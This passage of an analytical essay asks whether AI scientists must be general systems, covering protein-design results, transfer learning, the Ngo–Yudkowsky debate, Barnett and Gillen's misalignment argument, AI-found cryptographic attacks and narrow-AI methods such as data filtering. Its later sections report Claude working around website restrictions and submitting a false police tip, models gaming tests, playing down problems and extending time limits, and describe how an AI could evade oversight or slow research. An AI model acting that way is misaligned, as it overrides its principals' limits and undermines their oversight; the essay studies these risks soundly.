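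These problems make small differences meaningless, but the gap between GPT-6.2 and the newest specialised systems is probably too large for them to explain fully. The more serious difficulty is that specialised models did two of the three steps in both cases in OpenAI's laboratory test, so it did not compare a general system with a specialised one.

A second experiment tested GPT-6 models on sequences instead of shapes. The models rewrote the parts of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that touch the target, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound. This task is easier because it starts from a protein structure that already works.

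OpenAI also tested its models on computer-only benchmarks. Its best internal model succeeded in 43.7% of attempts to build a protein around a required structural feature, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. When OpenAI introduced an earlier protein model, it warned that such scores are often of limited value because they may not carry over to the laboratory. The models were weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for.

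A model trained mostly for other purposes can now do a step of protein design that required dedicated software a few years ago. This is evidence that broad training can produce specialised skill, but it doesn't show that broad training is the best way to get it.

### A general model running specialised tools

In experiments described in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic instead had Claude manage the project and leave the protein modelling to specialised programs. People gave Claude the names of 16 targets and a few basic facts about each. Claude read about the targets' biology, chose which part of each to bind, installed and ran open-source design programs, and returned 30 ranked designs per target after one or two days.

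Two laboratories tested all of Claude's designs unmodified. The measurements for one target were unusable. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, including 60% of those for VEGF-A and 54% of those for IL-7Rα. For the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition. In a side-by-side test, Claude's best RBX1 design bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winner.

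It is less clear how much of this came from Claude's breadth. People had written Claude a protocol of about 16,000 words, which named the design programs and required it to use at least seven of them. About a third of the protocol was scientific guidance, and the rest explained how to manage the budget, delegate to other agents and check results. Claude was also not compared with human experts using the same tools.

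Claude's rankings test its judgment more directly. They predicted binding only about as well as the specialised programs' confidence scores, on which Claude had largely relied. When those scores were misleading, Claude's wider knowledge did not make up for it. None of its 90 designs for the bacterial protein MBP bound to it, although the programs had scored them nearly as highly as designs for much easier targets.

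The specialised tools also performed well without Claude. NVIDIA reports that Proteina-Complexa, one of the programs Claude used, produced binders for 115 of 127 targets. Claude found 12 binders for TNFα, an inflammation protein on which both PXDesign and AlphaProteo had failed, but it needed 150 designs. Chai-2, another specialised system, had a 21% hit rate on the same target, according to *PXDesign*.

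Claude mainly replaced the person who would otherwise have spent days choosing settings and moving files between programs. This is useful because many laboratories have an interesting target but nobody with that expertise. The result supports the claim that a useful AI scientist needs access to tools, but it is little evidence of whether one can develop new concepts, because everyone involved already knew what a binder was and how to recognise a good one.

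### Does learning one subject help with another?

If breadth of training matters for its own sake, learning about one subject should improve performance on others. There is some evidence of this in language models. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) found that adding computer code to the training data improved models' reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% relative to training on text alone.

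Further training on mathematics has less consistent effects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that improved at mathematics improved little at other tasks. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at other tasks, while copies trained with reinforcement learning kept their other abilities and improved at some of them.

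One likely reason is that imitation changes how a model writes about everything, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts it mainly where its own attempts succeed or fail. Whatever the explanation, knowing which subjects a model was trained on is not enough to predict whether the training will transfer.

Most scientific data consists of measurements and simulations that language models never see. Shirley Ho, founder of the research collaboration Polymathic AI, argues in *Building an AI Polymath* (2026) for a single model that learns from all the natural sciences. Polymathic AI is trying to build one. Ho reasons that the boundaries between disciplines come from scientists, not from nature. The sun, a distant star and the hot gas in a fusion reactor obey the same physics, so a model that learned from all three might understand each of them better.

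Some early results support this. In 2023, McCabe and colleagues, also at Polymathic AI, trained one model on several kinds of simulated flow, and it matched or beat models that specialised in each kind. Ho reports that, in small and medium-sized tests, training first on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved a model's later performance on aerodynamics or astrophysics.

But all of these examples involve fluids. Water in an ocean and gas around a star both conserve mass and momentum, so a model can reuse much of what it learned about one to model the other. These examples don't show whether training on genomics would help with fluid dynamics, or whether training on chemistry would help with either. Ho acknowledges that nobody has a good way to measure how much knowledge transfers between disciplines. The most obvious test is to train one model on field A and then field B, train another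 on field B alone with the same total computing power, and compare their performance on field B. Running that test for every pair of fields would be very expensive.

Better predictions would still not amount to a new concept. Ho suggests that models with enough data may learn the fundamental laws of nature without developers building them in. The orbit experiments described earlier give reason to doubt this. The network did not learn Newton's law from ten million simulated solar systems, and the follow-up got better results by restricting the network's input, not by adding data from other fields. Ho also proposes turning trained networks into equations that people can read, which would at least show whether a broad model had found a law.

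### What it means when benchmark scores rise together

Language models that are good at one kind of test tend to be good at others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the scores of about 80 models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and found that a single number per model accounted for about 80% of the variation. Psychologists found a similar pattern in human test results more than a century ago and called it the general factor of intelligence.

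Scores on different tests can rise together without any ability helping another, so their correlation doesn't show that there is one underlying ability, or that a system cannot become very good at science without becoming good at everything else. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words does not make the child taller. For language models, the equivalent of age is the amount of computing power and data used in training. A developer with a larger budget usually adds more mathematics, more code and more of everything else, so all the scores rise.

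The correlation also depends on which models were compared, and nearly all of them came from developers trying to build general systems. If the comparison had included AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures very well but would fail every language test, the common factor would have looked weaker. The correlation therefore describes how developers have built language models so far. Testing whether a good scientist has to be good at other things would require training a model to do science while deliberately withholding other skills.

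The common factor still allows someone who knows a language model's scores on a few benchmarks to make a reasonable guess about the rest. Improvements can also reach subjects that benchmarks rarely cover. On OpenAI's measure of how well a model ranks mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and GPT-6.2 scored 0.57. The gain might come from better general reasoning or from more biology in the training data, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

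### Where general models are unreliable

Models with high average scores can still fail surprisingly easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

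Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The exam somewhat exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because every question in it is based on one that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

The same weakness appears in other tests. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people can solve. Given three attempts at each question, the best of eight models answered only 65.6% of them correctly at least once. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of library shelves with visible gaps between the books. Asked whether two more books would fit, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 answered no on every attempt. An AI that makes such mistakes might also misjudge whether a tube is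 properly connected or a sample has changed colour.

A model's mistakes matter less in research when something can catch them. In mathematics, a model can fail a thousand times and still succeed, because the proof checker Lean rejects the failed proofs and accepts the one that works. Progress there depends on the model's best attempt, but its worst attempt may matter more in a long experiment without a reliable scorer. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and never checks its work, it will complete a 20-step project without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

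A system does not need to be good at everything to contribute new ideas. The leading companies' models found a new method for the Riemann hypothesis and new abstractions for the unit-distance problem while such models were still miscounting objects in pictures. Such failures are a stronger objection to leaving a general model in charge of a laboratory than to using one as a source of ideas.

### Do human breakthroughs come from combining distant fields?

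Human science offers another way to study breadth of training. Many people believe that breakthroughs happen when someone connects two subjects for the first time. If so, an AI that has read about every field should have a large advantage over a specialised one.

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) tested a version of this idea in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, using 17.9 million papers. They compared how often pairs of journals were cited together with how often this would happen by chance. Two physics journals are a conventional pair, for example, while a physics journal and one on animal behaviour are an unusual pair. Papers that combined mostly conventional pairs with a few very unusual ones were about twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited.

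This finding is more limited than the popular belief. The successful papers drew mainly on one area and borrowed a little from others. Citations also measure attention, and a useful method or a popular review can attract thousands without containing a new concept.

A 2024 study found instead that breakthroughs more often replace an older answer to the same question than bring distant fields together. One sign of replacement is that later papers cite the new work and stop citing the old. Lavoisier's replacement of phlogiston with oxygen fits this pattern well, since it mainly required a thorough knowledge of chemistry.

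The two findings are compatible, because one concerns which papers attract attention and the other which papers make earlier work obsolete. But they favour different kinds of AI. If most breakthroughs replace an existing answer, a specialised system that knows one field's unsolved problems deeply might do better than its narrow training suggests. It would still have to recognise that the accepted answer was wrong, a kind of judgment that research agents have often lacked.

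Reading widely also doesn't guarantee unusual combinations. The research agents that Tang and Yang tested ran on language models trained on a far broader range of text than any scientist has read, yet the agents' ideas stayed closer to the papers they started from than human work did. Broad training gives a model the knowledge it needs for an unusual combination, but its later training or instructions have to encourage it to look for one.

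The breadth can also be spread across a team. Uzzi and colleagues found that teams were 37.7% more likely than solo authors to introduce unusual combinations into familiar subjects. General relativity replaced Newton's answer to an old question about gravity, and it did so by combining physics with a geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians had developed for other reasons. Einstein did not know this geometry well enough in 1912, so he asked Marcel Grossmann, who found the relevant mathematics and helped him learn it.

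## Why scientific ability may bring dangerous ability with it

An AI that is good at science in many fields might also have harmful skills, such as hacking, and a drive to use them to pursue outcomes against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Even without that drive, people could misuse the AI's skills, but an AI with both could cause a catastrophe on its own.

### Red cars and blue cars

In September 2021, the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several hours debating online whether an AI could be brilliant at science without being able or inclined to take over the world. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless developers change course. Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he expected AI to do most of the work of making its more powerful successors safe. That would require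 an AI that is excellent at research but does not try to seize power.

Ngo argued that such an AI is plausible because evolution did very little to optimise human brains for science. It favoured people who could survive in a harsh environment and gain influence over their tribe, and Einstein had to do physics with a brain that evolved for those purposes. Developers can train an AI on science directly, so it should reach Einstein's level at science well before it becomes equally good at taking over the world.

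Ngo added that human genes pass on almost nothing of what parents have learned. Each child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favors a very general ability to pursue goals in unfamiliar situations. A neural network keeps what it learned in training, so it needs that ability less. His example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals.

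Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones. Whatever the system learns about steering and braking will work for both colours. Developers might train it to refuse to drive a blue car, but it would still know how.

In his view, science and taking over the world have a similar amount in common, because both involve searching for actions that lead to a desired result. A mathematician looks for an intermediate theorem that would make the main one easier to prove, and a general looks for a bridge whose capture would make the city easier to take. Human history offers some support, since people can design cars even though they have no part of the brain for it, as they do for vision. If brains that evolved for chipping stone axes and dealing with other people can prove theorems, an AI that learned to prove theorems in an equally general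 way might be able to deal with people.

Yudkowsky also thought that someone who doesn't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily they can be separated. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make us lump distinct abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any intelligent being must both see and hear. The analogy with cars therefore can't settle the argument, since we would first need to know whether science and seeking power are more like red and blue cars or more like sight and hearing.

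### Yudkowsky's exception for mathematics

Yudkowsky made one large concession. The ABC conjecture concerns whole numbers that share no factors and satisfy a + b = c. It says, roughly, that c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, those primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210, so c is smaller than the product.

Yudkowsky thought that a "shallow mind" might be able to prove such a conjecture by memorising a huge number of simple proof patterns, learned from problems it set itself, and combining them in a very deep search. It would never need to understand mathematics as deeply as people do. He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out. Ngo had something more ambitious in mind, an AI that understood mathematics better than any person and perhaps understood little else.

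Yudkowsky considered the rest of science more dangerous than proving theorems, for three reasons. People have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a proof. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. It may also have to design experiments, which means planning actions for the sake of their consequences.

Ngo replied that an AI can meet these requirements to different degrees. Analysing a file of results from a particle collider is very different from controlling a body with cameras and microphones. An AI might also excel at experiments lasting a few hours but lose track of its work after a week, if its training never rewarded a longer memory.

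Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that only analysed other people's data might be safer than one that ran its own experiments. He was less confident that training an AI on short inputs would give it a short attention span. As he recalled, the language model Transformer-XL had trained on passages of about 380 tokens but could handle about 4,000. He also doubted that an AI with such limits could do anything powerful enough to stop someone else from building a more dangerous one.

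### What the proofs of 2026 suggest

AI has since proved theorems at least as famous as the ABC conjecture, but not in the way Yudkowsky imagined. The specialised prover AlphaProof is the closest match to his shallow mathematician, but Claude, a general model, and an expert working with it proved the Riemann hypothesis. We still don't know whether a shallow system could have found that proof, because developers have mostly worked on general models.

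The proofs give Ngo some support on the question of drive. These models can do mathematics that nobody had managed to do for more than a century, and nobody has reported that they tried to gain power while doing it. That doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who expected theorem-proving to lead to dangerous abilities more slowly than other useful work. The proofs also required no experiments or hypotheses about the physical world, so they avoided much of what he considered dangerous about science.

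The best AI mathematicians are also very good programmers, but this is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because developers trained them to be both. Huan and colleagues ran a better test, in which reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved some of a model's other abilities. This is some evidence for shared patterns, but the gains were far smaller than the analogy with cars would lead us to expect.

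### Barnett and Gillen's argument

Yudkowsky admitted that he had never found a good way to explain what science and taking over the world have in common. A more explicit argument comes from two other MIRI researchers, Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. It concerns projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb, and AI that would speed up such research about thirtyfold. At that speed the AI would be doing about 97% of the work, since people would contribute only one-thirtieth. The argument goes roughly as follows:

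1. People can specify a large scientific project only by its outcome. They can ask for a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient unharmed, but they can't list the steps, because they don't know them.
2. The project will run into new and varied obstacles that nobody can predict.
3. The AI will have to learn new facts and skills along the way, and will mostly have to decide for itself what to learn. Physicists on the atomic bomb project, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random samples to estimate quantities that are too hard to calculate directly.
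4. An AI that reliably succeeds under these conditions must be able to work out which actions lead to the outcome. It will therefore act to achieve outcomes.
5. Current training methods adjust an AI according to its behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. The outcomes the AI pursues will therefore probably differ from the ones its developers intended.
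6. Restrictions and human oversight will then be further obstacles to the AI's goals, and it will have the skills to get around them.

The argument depends most on step 4. The earlier steps describe what science is like, and the later steps matter only if the AI pursues outcomes.

Barnett and Gillen define an outcome goal using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another:

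I(actions; success | final state) ≈ 0

In other words, once you know how things turned out, knowing what the AI did tells you nothing more about whether it succeeded. A constraint such as "don't lie" works the other way round:

I(final state; compliance | actions) ≈ 0

Once you know what the AI said and did, you don't need to know the eventual result to judge whether it obeyed a rule. Many tasks combine outcomes with constraints. In chess, a player pursues an outcome, checkmate, under the constraint that every move must be legal.

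Their main reason for step 4 is that the alternative, memorising a response to every possible situation, is impractical. Suppose a project has 20 stages, each stage can go wrong in ten ways, and the right response depends on everything that has happened so far. There are then 10²⁰ possible histories. It is much more efficient to store a description of the desired outcome and work out a response when a problem appears. An AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles in this way will probably also overcome the next one of a similar kind.

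This argument is convincing about how an AI would behave within its project, but it does not show that the AI would care about anything outside it. A chess program looks for a way to win whatever its opponent does, yet it never tries to stop anyone from unplugging the computer, because that isn't a move in chess. An AI could search for a proof just as persistently and be just as indifferent to everything else. The argument is stronger for cancer research, where the problem includes money, laboratory access and the people who control them. An AI that has learned to overcome delays and shortages to finish a drug trial is already planning around those people.

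Barnett and Gillen accept that an AI can pursue outcomes and still obey constraints, but they worry that the constraints would be shallow. If developers train an AI to make money and punish it whenever it steals, it might learn only to avoid actions that look like stealing, and later pay someone else to steal for it. Punishing an AI for cheating on a test might give it the false belief that cheating never works, which it would drop once it learned otherwise.

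Events since 2024 have weakened one part of the argument. Barnett and Gillen listed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among their examples of large-scale science. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was at least as hard, and Claude pursued an outcome, a proof that Lean would accept, through many obstacles. But no one reported any sign of the behaviour in step 6. One could fairly reply that a human expert steered the work, so Claude did not run the project by itself. But that also means an AI can contribute a great deal to such a project without the full independence that the argument assumes.

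### Splitting science into checked steps

The best practical objection is that long projects do require someone to pursue an outcome, but people could do that instead of the AI. They could divide the project into short tasks, give each one to an AI, and check the result before starting the next. No single run of the AI would then need a distant goal.

Barnett and Gillen consider an AI assistant that does tasks equivalent to four hours of human work. To speed up research thirtyfold, a scientist who worked 12 hours a day would have to get through 90 of these tasks a day, equivalent to 360 hours of human work. This leaves eight minutes to read each result, understand it and choose the next task. The scientist would soon be approving work without understanding it, and the AI would in effect be directing the project.

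The calculation depends heavily on the speed-up. If research only had to go three times as fast, the same scientist would have nine tasks a day and 80 minutes for each, which is enough for a serious check. People who accept slower progress can therefore avoid much of the problem, although a less careful competitor might overtake them.

Barnett and Gillen also argue that short tasks need a shared memory. An AI that forgot everything after each task would spend the next four hours catching up, like a physicist who joined the atomic bomb project for one afternoon. But if it keeps what it has learned, it can make plans that last longer than one task. Today's agents often leave written notes for the next run. These notes are safer than a hidden memory because people can read them, but only if someone has time to do so and the AI has not concealed anything in them.

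Their last point is that some work makes sense only when it is complete. If a proof would take a person 12 hours, they say, a supervisor who sees only the first four hours can't tell whether the AI is making progress. This is less of a problem for mathematics now than it was in 2024, because Lean can check each lemma as soon as the AI finishes it. The supervisor still can't tell whether a lemma will be useful later, but can trust that a checked lemma is correct whatever the AI's motives were.

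Barnett and Gillen concede that supervision is easier for tasks with a checkable answer, such as proving a theorem or finding an algorithm for a well-defined problem. They think it is much harder for choosing a research direction, because a bad choice may look reasonable for years. An AI trying to slow down a project could recommend dead ends. The objection therefore works well for mathematics and much of programming, but less well for decisions about what to study, which are also the most likely to lead to a conceptual breakthrough.

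### Mathematics that breaks codes

Splitting up the work limits what an AI can pursue, but it doesn't make the results harmless. Some mathematics is dangerous because of what people can do with it. The clearest case is cryptography, which protects messages and payments with mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve.

HAWK was a proposed US standard for digital signatures meant to resist forgery even by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving it would reduce the steps needed to break a system from 2¹²⁸, for example, to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times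 fewer. PostQuantum.com (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had yet deployed it, so the discovery did no direct harm.

In November, Anthropic published four more papers by an internal Claude model. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Many new cryptographic systems rely on particular points in such a grid being hard to find. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system.

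The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. A typical example of quasi-polynomial growth is n^(log₂ n), which comes to about 10³⁰ steps for a problem of size 1,024, compared with about 10³⁰⁸ for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps. The attack applies only to some lattices with extra structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards that use lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve, and still advises organisations to continue moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

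These results are good evidence for Yudkowsky's analogy as far as skill is concerned. Proving that a lattice system is secure requires knowing which lattice problems are hard, and the same knowledge helps an attacker. It would be very difficult to train an AI to do only the defensive work. Restricting an AI to pure mathematics would not remove this danger, because the new algorithm is itself mathematics.

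The evidence comes from cryptography, which is unusually close to mathematics, so it doesn't extend to dangerous skills that are less mathematical, such as persuading a bank clerk to hand over a password. It also doesn't show whether an AI would be driven to look for weaknesses on its own, since finding them was the purpose of the work. And because the researchers published their findings, HAWK's designers were able to withdraw a flawed system before anyone relied on it.

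### Working around restrictions on real websites

Another set of incidents provides evidence about drive. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

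In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026).

Barnett and Gillen's argument predicts this kind of behaviour, in which Claude treated a restriction as one more obstacle to completing a task. It is weaker evidence that scientific ability is the cause, because Haiku models are Anthropic's smaller ones and filling in a web form takes no scientific talent. If a fairly weak model already works around restrictions, keeping an AI bad at science will not prevent the problem. Such a model's limited abilities may partly explain the lack of serious harm.

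The incidents also don't show that Claude had goals of its own, because it could just as well have been trying to complete its assigned task. The AI Scientist's attempts to extend its own time limit had a similar explanation. An AI that tried to gain power would need goals that lasted beyond the task.

In earlier incidents, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside websites during security tests. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) describes some people's view that these incidents show careless security by the companies, not AI slipping out of control. Both can be true, since poor security explains how a model could reach a real website but not why it carried on after meeting a restriction.

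*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes such behaviour as part of a wider pattern. To score well, current models often do things their developers did not intend, such as writing code that passes only the known tests or playing down problems in their work. Redwood calls this misbehaviour "somewhat incoherent", but thinks it increasingly looks like a general motive to do well in training and tests.

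### Does varied training favour seeking reward?

Whether such a motive develops may depend on how varied the training is. An AI can learn the right behaviour for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right. A reward-seeking AI has learned something more general, which is to work out what the grader will reward and do that, whether or not it is what the user wanted.

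Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that if total computing power stays the same, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes a million practice attempts, split evenly among ten kinds of task. It can practice a trick that works for only one kind in 100,000 of those attempts. With a thousand kinds, it can practice the same trick in only a thousand attempts, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be rewarded in all million. More variety therefore gives the general strategy a larger advantage, even if the model rarely tries it at first.

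In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training could make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however unlikely it was at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplied the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

If the prediction is right, a safe general AI scientist will be harder to build. Large scientific projects involve new and varied obstacles, so the obvious way to prepare an AI for them is to train it on many kinds of tasks. A system trained on only one kind would be more likely to learn tricks that don't work on others.

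But seeking reward is only one of the strategies that work everywhere. As a comment on *Physics of RL* points out, arithmetic also works in many environments and is not reward-seeking. The same is true of checking one's work and reading the instructions carefully. Training in varied environments should favour all of these, and reward-seeking gains an extra advantage only where the grader rewards something other than good work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes such cases, in which language models often learned to exploit deliberate loopholes in four games, although nobody had told them to.

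Direct evidence of reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so reward-seeking may depend on details that nobody has yet identified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also says it is far from certain that AIs will develop such motives.

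Good traits can spread just as bad ones can. OpenAI researchers found that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic scenarios, improved its behaviour on a broad range of safety tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main result on one open model, which also became better at resisting prompts that told it to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker on other models, perhaps because the training examples were not good enough or those models had less room to improve.

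## Ways to build a scientist that is narrow on purpose

Developers could build an AI scientist that lacks something it would need to cause a catastrophe, instead of training a general AI and hoping that it picks up good traits. The scientist might have no knowledge of people, no knowledge of dangerous facts, no goals, or no way to act. Each of these restrictions could also remove something that science needs.

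### Training only on science and mathematics

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a plan called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which reveal what a network is computing, to check that its computations are only about those subjects.

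The aim is to keep the model from learning about people. To deceive its supervisors, an AI has to predict what they will notice and believe, which is hard without knowing something about people. Hubinger also suggests that a network that models agents such as people is more likely to become an agent itself.

Ordinary scientific papers would make poor training data for a deliberately narrow scientist because they also teach a model about people. A paper about vaccines discusses people, and even in a physics paper the authors answer rivals and try to persuade reviewers. AlphaGeometry learned from synthetic theorems that a deduction engine generated, which shows that an AI for a small field can do without such text. Few sciences have an engine like that, so a STEM AI would have to manage without most of what scientists have written, usually with no similar substitute.

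Hubinger points out that a STEM AI could not do alignment research, because aligning an AI with people means thinking about people. It might speed up technology, including the development of more powerful AI, without making any of it safer. The restriction could also fail if the model solved a permitted problem by designing another AI that did not share its limits. Nor would the restriction prevent dangerous mathematical discoveries like the attack on lattice cryptography.

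### Removing dangerous topics from the training data

Data filtering is a milder restriction. Developers train the model on most of the usual text and leave out selected material, such as anything that might help someone make a biological weapon.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this kind of filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models' general knowledge barely declined, but they did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to complete a sentence instead of choosing from a list. They were also substantially resistant to further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, so filtering gives less protection when the model can search the internet.

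Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text, since a long article on cell biology may contain only two worrying sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced the models' medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, but harmed their other abilities less. It also worked better as the models grew. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

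A developer could release the filtered version to the public and give trusted scientists a complete one. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so the developer could add the missing material later without starting again. Adding it would be much more expensive for an outsider.

Developers have also filtered the training data of specialised models. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but had little effect on its predictions for other proteins. Further training may undo this protection. Researchers improved some of the potentially dangerous abilities of Evo 2, a DNA model, by training it on the viral genomes its developers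 had excluded.

Leaving out a dangerous topic hinders science more when the discovery we want is close to that topic. An AI mathematician would need little virology. But an AI vaccine designer has to know how a virus enters cells and escapes the immune system, and someone trying to make the virus more harmful would want the same facts. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that dangerous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations, so simple filters cannot separate them. A model that reasons well might also work out some of the missing facts from what remains.

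### Removing knowledge after training

Developers can instead train a model on everything and then try to make it forget parts of it, which researchers call unlearning. Because related facts overlap inside a network, removing some can damage others that scientists want to keep.

*Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a trained model's internal activity on dangerous topics. The two were about equally effective on ordinary tests, and both had little effect on general ability. Filtering held up better on average against an automated search for prompts that bypass the protection.

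*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes leaving the dangerous knowledge in the model. During further training, the model's developers put a special marker in front of every dangerous sentence, so that the model learns to keep this material separate from the rest. This should reduce the model's scientific ability less than erasing the knowledge would. Because the knowledge remains, the method restricts how people can use the model more than what it contains. Someone with complete control of the model could presumably add the marker or train the separation away.

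Developers can also train the network so that dangerous knowledge collects in one small part of it. They can then delete that part from the public version and keep it in the version for trusted users.

### When a narrow skill needs broader training

All these methods work only if a scientist can do without the missing material. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) reports a case in which a network could not learn a narrow skill without broader training.

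In one experiment, networks received strings of 64 digits, each 0 or 1. In each of four easy tasks, the network had to say whether a different set of four digits contained an odd or even number of 1s, without being told which four mattered. In a hard task, it had to do the same for all 16 of these digits together.

The researchers trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. When they mixed in the easy tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. Only a fifth of those examples came from the hard task.

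A network that has found 15 of the hard task's 16 digits still does no better than guessing, because the last digit can always change the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose the four used in an easy task. A network that has learned the easy tasks only has to combine their four answers to solve the hard one.

An AI scientist's discovery may also depend on simpler skills that training on data from its own field never rewards separately. A specialised system could then fail however much of that data it had, while a more broadly trained system succeeded. People might conclude that the discovery required general intelligence, when the specialised system had only lacked training in a few simpler skills.

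But the broader training in this experiment was not very broad. The easy tasks were exactly the components of the hard one, and nothing suggests that training on unrelated subjects would have helped. Someone who knew what a discovery required could teach that to a system that remained quite narrow. However, nobody knows what a future discovery will require, and training on everything is one way to avoid having to guess.

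Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and do not know how common the effect is in real subjects. They give self-driving cars as an example of systems that do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

If a model needs breadth only to learn, developers could train a general model and then cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this by teaching networks two unrelated hard tasks, then deleting the neurons that weren't needed for one of the tasks. The networks often kept some ability at the other task, and a little more training improved it. The tasks separated much more cleanly when, before deleting neurons, the researchers trained the network with a penalty that pushed it to use fewer of them. They then could not recover the unwanted task.

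They also tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, into a specialist in Python programming. Deleting neurons and then retraining the model took less data than training a model of the same size from scratch. But deleting neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, which suggests that the Python skills were spread throughout the network. The team did not test what else the smaller models could still do, so the result is better evidence of efficiency than of safety. Even a perfect version of this method would require somebody to build the general model first and keep it secure.

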